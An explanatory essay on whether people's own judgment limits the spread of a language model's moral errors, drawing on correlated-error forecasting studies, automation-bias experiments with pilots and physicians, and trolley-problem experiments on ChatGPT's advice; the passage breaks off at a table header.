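# Does Human Judgment Filter AI Moral Advice Enough to Limit the Spread of a Model's Errors?

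## How a model's moral error spreads and what a human filter would do

People ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which run on large language models, for moral advice, such as whether to report a colleague, how much they owe an ageing parent, or whether a lie to a friend was excusable. Human advisers often answer such questions badly too, but a thoughtless friend misleads only a few people, while a single model advises an enormous number. Whether that difference matters depends on what people do with the advice, since they can disregard it. How much of a model's moral error they filter out is an empirical question.

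### One file, many conversations

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training fixes. The argument from scale starts from the fact that a company running a popular model loads the same weights on every machine that serves it. In 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered that tens of thousands of identical servers load one unchanging file, in a comment reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's website. So if training has left a moral mistake in the weights, such as a readiness to excuse a certain kind of deception, every copy has it, and it can recur wherever somebody asks a question that touches it. *Correlated error* is the same mistake occurring in many places at once because all the copies share their weights. *Scale amplification* is the multiplication of one model's moral error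 by the number of people it advises or acts for.

That number can be very large. OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The count is OpenAI's own, the company runs more than one model, and much of what people type has nothing to do with ethics. Still, if one user in a hundred asked ChatGPT a moral question in a given week, 12 million people would receive its moral advice.

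Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, published January 21, 2026), which raises a version of this worry. It gives reasons for Claude to be slow to act on its own moral judgment, for instance when it finds evidence of fraud in the middle of a task. One reason is scale, since "errors can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may then be harder to correct. A passage on honesty adds that Claude speaks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat its replies as policies, by imagining a thousand different users who all send the same message.

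The general problem predates chatbots, and Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized it in 2021 as algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from single-crop farming. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker who adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would, because the failures are correlated.

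Copies of one model do not give word-for-word identical answers, since chatbots choose their words partly at random and users phrase their questions differently, but their mistakes largely coincide. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports on simulated markets in which AI agents bet on 50 yes-or-no questions. Errors in separate runs of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68 (0.59 for Llama models and 0.83 for Mistral), where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. By a standard formula, *n* forecasters whose errors correlate at ρ are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies are then worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and any larger number is worth less than 1/ρ, or about 1.5. A market of ten copies got 67.6 percent of the questions right and a single copy 70.2 percent, so the extra copies brought no visible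 improvement, though the difference is within the margin of error.

Switching to another company's chatbot may help less than one would hope. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, now older models from three different companies, 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 when questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data were left out.

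Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that the claim that models agree "too much" depends on what one takes independence to look like, and on which models and questions one picks. Spiro's measure, for example, defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two strangers who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without any common influence. Part of the 0.77 therefore probably reflects outcomes that surprised everybody. The objection is weaker for copies of a single model, because they have an identifiable common cause in the file they share. These figures also come from forecasts, not moral judgments, and we can't assume that the same correlations hold for ethics. But the mechanism is the same, and it would be odd if copies of one model shared their other mistakes but not their moral ones.

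### The reply that advice is only advice

The usual answer is that a chatbot only advises. Philosophers who welcome machine advice have built this into their designs. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed a system modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, their advisor takes into account the principles and values of the person who asks. It is meant to improve that person's decision, but the person still makes it. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such a system would respect people's moral autonomy and even enhance it.

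A *human filter* is a person's own evaluation of a model's advice before acting on it. On the strongest version of the view that this filter limits the spread of a model's errors, people can catch bad advice because they have information the model lacks. A woman who asks whether to break with her brother knows him, while the model has only three paragraphs about him, so she can see that the advice does not fit. Other people who receive the same advice have different upbringings and different things at stake, so they judge it differently and do not all act on the same error. If she acts badly anyway, her friends will tell her so, her employer may step in, and the courts can deal with the worst acts. On this view, a model that gives bad advice to a million people has only made suggestions, and each person must still decide whether to act on them.

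Companies already rely on such filters. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, Anthropic's usage policy requires that a qualified human be able to review Claude's recommendations about a person's health or finances, and that the person know an AI was involved.

Calling an AI's output "only advice" can mean that the AI is less to blame for wrong acts that follow, or that fewer wrong acts follow because people judge the advice. On blame, Anthropic tells Claude that harm it causes directly is generally worse than harm that comes about through someone else's free choice, and compares a locksmith who burgles a house with one who taught the burglar. That may well be right, but blame can shift from the adviser to the person advised without preventing any wrong acts. Only the second claim answers the argument from scale, and it can be false in a given case because people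 sometimes rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves (automation bias).

Friends, employers and courts also filter the model's errors, provided they reach their views without the model. But the friend the woman calls may have asked the same chatbot the same question, and her manager may use it to draft the reprimand. In either case, the second opinion partly repeats the first. Going by Spiro's figures, a friend who uses a rival chatbot may not be much better placed. Courts are more independent, but they are slow and don't deal with most moral failures, such as a cruel message or a promise broken for no good reason.

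Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had already spread to people. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' answers. But forecasters who were learning the truth would have moved about as much, and once Spiro allowed for that, no clear influence of the models remained. This gives the reply some support, but not much. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The second set of forecasts came from early 2023, before anyone could consult the models Spiro used for comparison. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than those models, so they had good reason to ignore them, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a moral problem has usually not established that he is the better judge.

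### The filter in numbers

A simple model makes the disagreement precise. It is an illustration only: its numbers are invented and come from no study.

Suppose that an AI gives advice to *N* people who face the same moral question, and that its advice is wrong on a share *e* of such questions. Without advice, a share *b* of the people act wrongly. After wrong advice the share is *p_w*, and after right advice it is *p_r*. *Pass-through* is the share of the change that advice could make in people's judgments or acts that it does make. Wrong advice can only do damage among the 1 − *b* who would otherwise have acted rightly, and it adds *p_w* − *b* wrong acts per person, so its pass-through is

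(*p_w* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

Right advice can only help the share *b* who would otherwise have gone wrong, so its pass-through is

(*b* − *p_r*)/*b*.

A value of 0 means that nobody budges and a value of 1 that the advice settles the matter.

Suppose *N* = 1,000,000, *e* = 0.05, *b* = 0.20, *p_w* = 0.50 and *p_r* = 0.10. The pass-through, which divides the change in behavior by the room for change, is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, for wrong advice and 0.10/0.20, or 0.5, for right advice. People therefore resist wrong advice somewhat more, even though it moves 30 people in a hundred and right advice moves only 10. Right advice moves fewer because most people would have acted rightly without it.

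| Who decides | Wrong acts when the AI is wrong | Wrong acts when the AI is right | Average over questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without advice | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People advised by one model | 500,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| The AI alone | 1,000,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

On a question that the model gets wrong, its advice produces 300,000 wrong acts that would not otherwise have happened. Had the AI acted for everyone with no human decision in between, the extra would have been 800,000. The filter has stopped 500,000 wrong acts, which is a real achievement, and has let through a number that no human adviser could cause. The last two rows also mark the difference between an *advisory setting*, in which the AI recommends and a person decides whether to act, and an *agentic setting*, in which the AI itself takes actions with no human decision before each one. (The last row assumes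 that the AI carries out exactly what it would have advised.)

In the right-hand column, which averages over all questions, advice from this model leads to 80,000 fewer wrong acts than no advice. Anyone who cares only about averages should welcome that advice, but should prefer the AI acting alone, which would lead to only 50,000 wrong acts. The AI alone does better here than people with its advice as long as it errs on fewer than one question in six. Human judgment adds wrong acts on the 95 percent of questions where the model is right and prevents them on the other 5 percent. The case for the filter depends on those few questions, and on how bad it is for so many people to make the same mistake at once.

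A million separate advisers, each wrong 5 percent of the time and independently of the others, would lead to the same average of 120,000 wrong acts per question. On any one question, about 50,000 of them would err, and the number of wrong acts would almost always be within about a thousand of that average. The single model's correlated errors concentrate the harm in a few large failures, with 500,000 wrong acts on one question in twenty and 100,000 on each of the others.

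Suppose next that people grow warier of AI and give all of its advice, good and bad, half the weight. This is *uniform discounting*. Both pass-throughs fall by half, so the damage on a question the model gets wrong drops from 300,000 extra wrong acts to 150,000, and the average benefit drops from 80,000 to 40,000. Advice that did more good than harm before still does, but it does less of both. *Selective rejection* means rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice. If people halved the pass-through of wrong advice alone, the damage on the question the model gets wrong would again be 150,000, but the average benefit would rise from 80,000 to 87,500. Anthropic has a similar standard for healthy reliance on AI, which is that people's trust should respond to whether the source is reliable. To show that people filter moral advice usefully, an experiment must therefore find that they are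 more skeptical when a machine's advice is bad, not just that they are skeptical of it in general.

If the human filter's strength stays constant, the number of extra wrong acts still grows with the audience, *N*. It equals *N* times the pass-through of wrong advice times 1 − *b*. With a pass-through of 0.375, the filter cuts 800,000 extra wrong acts to 300,000, but the number returns to 800,000 once the audience reaches 2.67 million. ChatGPT's audience has grown by a larger factor, from 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to OpenAI figures collected by IT之家. If the number of people asking a given moral question tripled in the same period, the pass-through would have had to fall to a third of its earlier value to keep the number of extra wrong acts steady. Growth also multiplies the good that right advice does, so more users need not make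 a model worse on average, but we can't infer that the worst case is tolerable from the fact that most people think for themselves.

Suppose each person first consults one friend and goes ahead with a wrong act only if the friend also misjudges it. A friend who has not asked the AI misjudges 20 percent of cases, which would reduce the 500,000 wrong acts to 100,000. A friend who has received the same wrong advice misjudges 50 percent, so consulting them still helps, but 250,000 wrong acts remain. Even that reduction assumes that the person and the friend do not tend to make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to the AI.

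The example gives *b* the same value on every question, but models learn from human writing and may go wrong on the same questions as people. Spiro found that before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' biases already resembled the models' biases topic by topic. The correlation was 0.87, though it covered only five topics and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the same goes for moral judgments, *b* is higher on the questions that the model gets wrong. If *b* is 0.60 on those questions and the pass-through is unchanged, the model adds 150,000 wrong acts instead of 300,000, because fewer people remain for it to mislead. The total is then 750,000, and friends who think for themselves are wrong more often than right.

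### What "wrong" and "enough" can mean

All this assumes that someone can tell when moral advice is wrong. Hardly anyone would dispute that a model was wrong to advise a user to pocket a blind customer's change. Researchers can use consensus as the standard when nearly everyone agrees on the answer. But consensus has sometimes been badly mistaken, and it can't settle the questions on which people most want advice.

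The alternative is to measure the advice against the person's own considered view. Philosophers say such a view is in reflective equilibrium when the person has adjusted their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Giubilini and Savulescu say their advisor would help people reach this state. By this standard, identical advice can be right for one user and wrong for another, so an error need not affect all *N* people at once, and *e* depends partly on who is asking. But advice can also change the view it is measured against. A user who comes to agree with the chatbot will report that it was right, so a fair test has to establish what the person thought before the advice, or what they think after time to reflect without it. When a dilemma has no agreed answer, researchers can still give different people opposite advice. If both kinds of advice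 shift people's judgments equally, people are following the adviser whatever it recommends.

Whether a filter is strong enough depends on what it is compared with. Compared with a human adviser, it is strong enough if people follow bad advice from a chatbot no more readily than bad advice from a friend or a priest. This is a natural test for one person but a weak one for a population, because the same pass-through with a vastly larger *N* still means vastly more wrong acts. Compared with an AI that acts alone, the filter prevents a share of the possible damage equal to 1 minus the pass-through of wrong advice, or 62.5 percent in the example. That figure isolates the effect of the human decision, so it is the relevant one for comparing advisory settings with agentic ones.

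The damage also depends on how quickly the error is corrected. If 10,000 people a day put the question to the model in the example, its wrong advice causes 3,000 extra wrong acts a day and takes a hundred days to cause 300,000. If the company finds and fixes the mistake on the tenth day, the total is 30,000, even if no one's judgment changes. Because the model's copies are identical, one new file corrects every later conversation, while a million human advisers with the same bad idea would each need persuading. But someone has to discover the mistake first. A user who sees that a piece of advice is wrong can refuse it and report it. A user who vaguely distrusts everything the chatbot produces has nothing specific to report, and one who follows bad advice without noticing its influence won't report it either.

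## Automation bias in cockpit aids and language models

People should be best at catching bad advice when they can check it against a plain fact. Moral questions rarely allow this, but many experiments on automated aids do, so they give a rough idea of how well people catch errors under good conditions. Much of the early work was on aviation, where computers were taking over the job of watching the instruments.

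Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as when a pilot overlooks an engine fire because the warning light stayed dark. They make a *commission error* when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary information in front of them, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the light came on.

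### A simulated flight with reliable gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computerized aid in a simulated flight with people who did not. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, evidently describes the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times in all.

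Half the students had only the map and the gauges. The other half also had an aid that announced these events and displayed the action to take. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events and give faulty prompts, and told them the map and gauges were always accurate. A student could therefore check any prompt by glancing at another part of the same screen.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
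|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 18% | 6% |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3% | 41% |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | about 0% | 65% |

(The zero is not in the report, but it follows from the unaided group's other scores. The 3 percent and the 18 percent are not quite comparable, because on the silent events any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing.)

Only one student resisted all six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter of the students followed every one. Yet on average the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its prompts were correct when 94 percent were.

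On these numbers, correct prompts removed about 69 percent of the errors that students would otherwise have made, a pass-through of 0.69. The pass-through for wrong prompts was 0.65. The students resisted wrong prompts only slightly more than correct ones, even though they could see a perfectly reliable check. But some errors after correct prompts were probably slips of the finger or lapses of attention rather than refusals, so the students may have been more selective than these figures suggest.

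Students with the aid got an average of 88.67 of the 100 events right, and students without it averaged 83.68. A student who obeyed every prompt and did nothing else would have got 88 right. The aided students correctly handled between five and six of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but they got about five of the other 88 wrong, so their own judgment added almost nothing to the total. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided group outperformed the aided one. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of all 100. As in the invented example of the million people, advice improved the average but caused many errors where it was wrong.

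Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a more realistic test, in which professional pilots did no better than the laboratory students, who may not have cared much whether an imaginary aircraft stayed on course. The pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would confirm a real fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. People who say they would never act on a computer's message alone may therefore sincerely believe it and be mistaken.

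### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which is the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. They argue that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The students in the simulator could not put off the joystick task, so they left the gauges to the aid.

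Trust makes this worse, and people learn to trust an aid from experience. When an aid is nearly always right, people who skip a check save effort and almost never suffer for it, so they have less and less reason to check. They are then unprepared for the aid's first failure. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied that first failure after a run of good performance in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, and found that wrong advice harmed accuracy much more than missing advice did.

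Skitka's explanation is more social. In her experiment, students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. She told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. The article also compares the effect to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, with the computer as a group member. It adds that people may treat a computer as an authority and assume it is smarter than they are. Neither cause requires a heavy workload, so both could affect someone using a chatbot at home.

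Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A second experiment in Skitka's report found that one kind of training reduced some errors. It tested 144 students in the same simulator, some alone and some in pairs, after different kinds of training. Telling them that they *must* verify every prompt made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the prompts. Teaching them about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. Students taught this way still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts (43 percent), compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training.

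The pairs did no better than the students who flew alone. The co-pilot was supposed to watch the same screen and speak up, but also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems, which probably made watching harder. The result is relevant to the hope that friends will catch what a user misses, because a second person adds little if both of them leave the checking to the same machine.

Expertise seems to give some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when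 it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly. They were more than twice as likely as inexperienced radiologists to give the correct rating when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

### Physicians with a chatbot

A cockpit aid flashes a short command, whereas a language model explains its reasons in fluent paragraphs, which could make its errors easier to spot or more convincing. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference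 sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for a randomly chosen half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and the group given some bad advice averaged 73.3 percent. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1 percent in the other. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for the leading diagnosis.

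A wrong recommendation had a larger effect than these averages suggest, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole gap in leading diagnoses comes from the other three. The gap on those cases must then be twice as large, with accuracy falling from about 90 percent to about 62 percent. The adjusted gap implies a steeper fall. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger still. On this estimate, most of the physicians reached the right diagnosis despite the errors, so they filtered errors better than the students in the simulator did.

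The trial's strength is that the researchers inserted the errors themselves and randomly assigned which physicians would see them. In ordinary practice it is hard to tell whether physicians recognize bad advice, because models and physicians both tend to err on difficult cases. A physician who agrees with a mistaken recommendation may have been misled by it or may have made the same mistake independently. In the trial, both groups had the same patients and, apart from chance, equally good physicians. Only the quality of the advice differed, so the gap between the groups measures how far selective rejection fell short. If the physicians had spotted every altered recommendation and diagnosed those patients just as well without it, there would have been no gap.

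But the trial had no group that worked without advice. A physician who recognizes a bad recommendation still lacks the good one that the other group received, and may score lower for that reason alone. The gap therefore combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help, and pass-through can't be calculated separately for wrong and right advice. The errors were also far more common than a real chatbot's would be. A physician who gets bad advice in half the cases may catch one error early and then check the rest more carefully. In daily use, where most recommendations are sound, people have less reason to stay alert.

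Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include an unaided group, though they tested people on puzzles. They gave 1,372 people problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and did so on more than half of the trials. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some problems and wrong on others, at random. In the first of three studies, accuracy was 25 percentage points above the unaided level when the assistant was right and 15 points below it when the assistant was wrong.

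Accuracy fell less than it rose, but whether this shows selective rejection depends on how much room it had to move in each direction. If a share *a* of people solve the problems unaided, pass-through is 0.15/*a* for wrong answers and 0.25/(1 − *a*) for right ones. The two are equal when *a* is 0.375. If half of the unaided answers were right, the figures would be 0.3 and 0.5, and people would have resisted errors to a useful degree. If only 30 percent were right, pass-through would have been higher for wrong answers.

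Across Shaw and Nave's three studies, people accepted faulty AI answers 73.2 percent of the time and overruled them 19.7 percent of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica report, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. They did so even though some answers, such as the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem, can be checked with one subtraction. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them into an error. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more deferred to it more, and that a faulty assistant lowered accuracy regardless of time pressure or rewards for right answers.

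*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial meant to make physicians more selective about AI advice. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a red, amber or green light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights flagged the particular recommendations that deserved suspicion, whereas Skitka's students had received general warnings and still followed 43 percent of the wrong prompts.

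The lights, however, were based on the average ratings of three other language models. These models could expose the errors because the researchers had planted them only in ChatGPT's recommendations. When ChatGPT makes errors that nobody planted, the other models may well share them, if diagnosis is anything like the forecasting questions in Spiro's study. The light would then be green for a wrong recommendation, and a physician who had learned to rely on it might be worse off than one with no light.

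### Advice with no gauge to check

A woman who asks a chatbot whether to break with her brother has no gauge or laboratory result to check the answer against. If she follows bad advice, she may never find out, because she won't see how life would have gone without the break. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. This suggests that people would be more likely to accept bad moral advice than a false fire alarm.

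The difference may be smaller than it looks, though. The students had a perfectly accurate gauge and still followed 65 percent of the wrong prompts. If people often ignore a check, they lose less by not having it.

Nearly everyone also comes to moral questions with convictions, whereas the students in the simulator had no opinion about a gauge before looking at it, and a physician may have none about an unfamiliar set of symptoms. A chatbot that recommended keeping a blind customer's change would contradict one of those convictions. This is the best reason to expect human judgment to filter errors better in ethics than it did in the cockpit.

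People reject advice that conflicts with their convictions, but this filters out wrong advice only if the convictions are right. A father who is certain that his grown daughter owes him obedience will dismiss good advice about her. Convictions therefore filter best on questions that most people would have got right anyway, and people don't usually seek advice on those. They seek it when their convictions conflict or don't settle the question, and then they are more like the physician with the unfamiliar symptoms.

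The causes of automation bias also carry over unevenly. The woman has no aircraft to steer while she reads the answer, so the competition for attention that Parasuraman and Manzey describe should affect her less. But Shaw and Nave's participants had nothing to steer either, and they still accepted wrong answers. Trust is harder to predict, because a pilot learns to trust an aid by seeing it turn out right, and nobody can check a chatbot's ethical advice in the same way. People might instead trust its moral advice because it has been right about tax forms and recipes, but none of these experiments tested that.

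A chatbot also gives reasons for its advice, and a reader can find fault with them even when there is no fact to look up. But in medicine, at least, explanations of an AI's recommendations do not consistently reduce automation bias, and they sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, according to the same review.

Omission errors may be the harder kind to catch in ethics. Suppose the chatbot's answer deals sensibly with the woman's anger and her brother's behavior but never mentions their mother, who would have to spend every holiday with one child or the other. The answer contains nothing false or offensive to her convictions, so she has nothing to reject. She would have to think of her mother unprompted, much as the students had to notice a gauge in the red when the aid did not alert them. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of those events, while students without it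 missed 3 percent.

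## ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem

Giving different people opposite advice is one way to test the human filter on a question with no agreed answer. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) did this with the first public version of ChatGPT in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In their earlier experiments, beginning with *Zombies in the loop?* (2022), the AI gave recommendations without reasons, and people followed them readily even when there were warning signs. ChatGPT also gives reasons, which might help people see through bad advice or might make it more convincing.

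On December 14, 2022, two weeks after its release, the researchers asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side.

A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents through an online panel and gave each of them one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the *switch* dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the *bridge* dilemma, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, tend to accept the sacrifice in both cases, while followers of Kant object to using the stranger merely as a means to save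 others. Most people favor flipping the switch and oppose pushing the stranger.

Participants read one of ChatGPT's answers before giving their own judgment. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, an AI chatbot. For the others, they attributed the same words to "a moral advisor" and removed every reference to ChatGPT. Two dilemmas, two sides, two sources and three wordings made 24 conditions. Afterwards, participants had to identify who had advised them and which side the advice took. The researchers analyzed only the responses of the 767 participants (41 percent) who answered both questions correctly, as they had announced in advance.

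In the bridge dilemma, 63 percent of people judged that pushing the stranger was right when ChatGPT advised it, compared with 25 percent when ChatGPT advised against it. The advice therefore determined which view the majority took. When people were told that the same advice came from a moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 percent. Advice from either source also shifted judgments in the switch dilemma toward the option it recommended.

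Krügel and colleagues conclude that knowing the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Their results for the switch dilemma clearly support this. In the bridge dilemma, the gap between the two groups was 38 points when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT and 55 when it was attributed to a moral advisor, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). ChatGPT's name may therefore have weakened the advice's influence a little, but it did so in both directions, which suggests that people discounted the advice uniformly rather than rejecting it selectively.

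### How much of the advice got through

If pushing the stranger is wrong, 63 percent of people reached the wrong judgment after wrong advice from ChatGPT, compared with 25 percent after right advice. If pushing is right, the figures are 75 and 37 percent. Wrong judgments were 38 points more common after wrong advice in both cases, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether pushing is right.

But every participant received advice, so we don't know what people would have thought without it. If a share *q* of people would have approved of pushing had they received no advice, the pass-through of the advice to push is (0.63 − *q*)/(1 − *q*), and that of the advice not to push is (*q* − 0.25)/*q*. The average of the two, weighted by the share of people each could have swayed (1 − *q* and *q*), is 0.38 for any value of *q*. ChatGPT's advice therefore had a little over a third of the effect it could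 have had. For the moral advisor, the average was 0.55.

On these numbers, most of the change that ChatGPT's advice could have made did not happen. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023), a talk on the series, therefore goes too far when it calls the human in the loop (the person who stands between a machine's output and the final decision) "a placebo rather than a panacea".

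Whether people resisted wrong advice more than right advice depends on *q*. At 0.40, the two pass-throughs would be about equal. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the experiment in Japan and compared the results with the answers of 111 people who had received no advice, 22.5 percent of whom approved of pushing. If unaided Americans would have answered the same way, the advice not to push had no effect, and the advice to push had a pass-through of about 0.52. Anyone who thinks pushing is wrong would then conclude that only the bad advice influenced people, while a utilitarian, who thinks pushing is right, would conclude that people filtered out the bad advice completely.

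Ikeda's results are evidence against the view that human judgment filters AI moral advice in one dilemma and evidence for it in the other. In the switch dilemma, people without advice were split almost evenly, and advice for either side moved judgments toward that side. Whichever side is right, some wrong advice therefore influenced judgments. In the bridge dilemma, neither advice from ChatGPT nor advice attributed to an expert had any detectable effect. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may have little effect on judgments that come from strong negative feelings, and that Japanese participants may have been especially resistant to it. The comparison with unadvised judgments is not ideal, because the group without advice answered about three weeks earlier and filled in other questionnaires at the same time.

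Krügel and colleagues excluded 59 percent of their recruits, which is another reason for caution. People who can't say what the advice was probably paid little attention to it, so leaving them out may exaggerate its influence. If the advice had no effect on them, and the same share failed the checks in every condition, the gap among all recruits would be about 16 points instead of 38. But people who ask a chatbot a question usually read the answer, so the attentive participants may be the better guide to real users. Unlike real users, though, the participants had not asked for advice, and nothing depended on their judgment. They were also judging a dilemma, whether to push a stranger off a bridge, that hardly anyone will ever face.

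The ChatGPT of 2022 also contradicted itself, unlike the single adviser with a fixed error in the argument from scale. If a million people had asked it about the bridge and half had received each answer, about 440,000 would have approved of pushing, on the percentages above. The number would have been 630,000 if the model had always recommended pushing, and 250,000 if it had always advised against it. A more consistent model can therefore do more good or more harm, because its advice moves everyone in the same direction.

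By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote their follow-up paper, ChatGPT recognized the trolley problem and took neither side. But they point out that everyday dilemmas are varied and subtle, and that a chatbot may give advice on one without recognizing it as a dilemma.

### Influence that people did not notice

The researchers also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80 percent said yes. Judging by that figure alone, those participants could all have been right, because ChatGPT's advice could produce a 38-point gap between two groups of equal size by changing the minds of only 19 percent of the people in them.

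The better evidence comes from participants' answers about how they would have judged without advice. Advice was assigned at random, so if people could discount its influence, these answers should have been about the same whichever advice they had read. Instead, in both dilemmas, people who had read advice in favor of the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. For ChatGPT's advice, this gap was not significantly smaller than the gap in their actual judgments, so the people who said they would have judged differently can't have been mainly those ChatGPT had swayed. Participants were better at discounting the moral advisor's influence, but only in the bridge dilemma and only in part.

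Krügel and colleagues conclude that people adopted ChatGPT's random stance as their own. Some may instead have wanted to appear consistent with the judgment they had just given. But if the researchers are right, greater willpower or skepticism toward AI would not fix this flaw in the filter, because people can't correct for an influence they don't know about.

Participants thought less highly of one another than of themselves. Only 67 percent believed that the others would have judged the same way without advice, and 79 percent considered themselves more ethical than the others. People can evidently accept that chatbots sway the public without seeing a need to guard against it themselves.

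### Advice without arguments

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people were persuaded by ChatGPT's arguments. In May 2023 they reused two of its answers, one for pushing the stranger and one against. Some participants saw the whole answer, while others saw only the recommendation. In all, 1,269 people passed the same two checks as before.

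The table gives the percentage of people who judged that pushing was right, along with the bridge results from the first experiment.

| Experiment | Supposed source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
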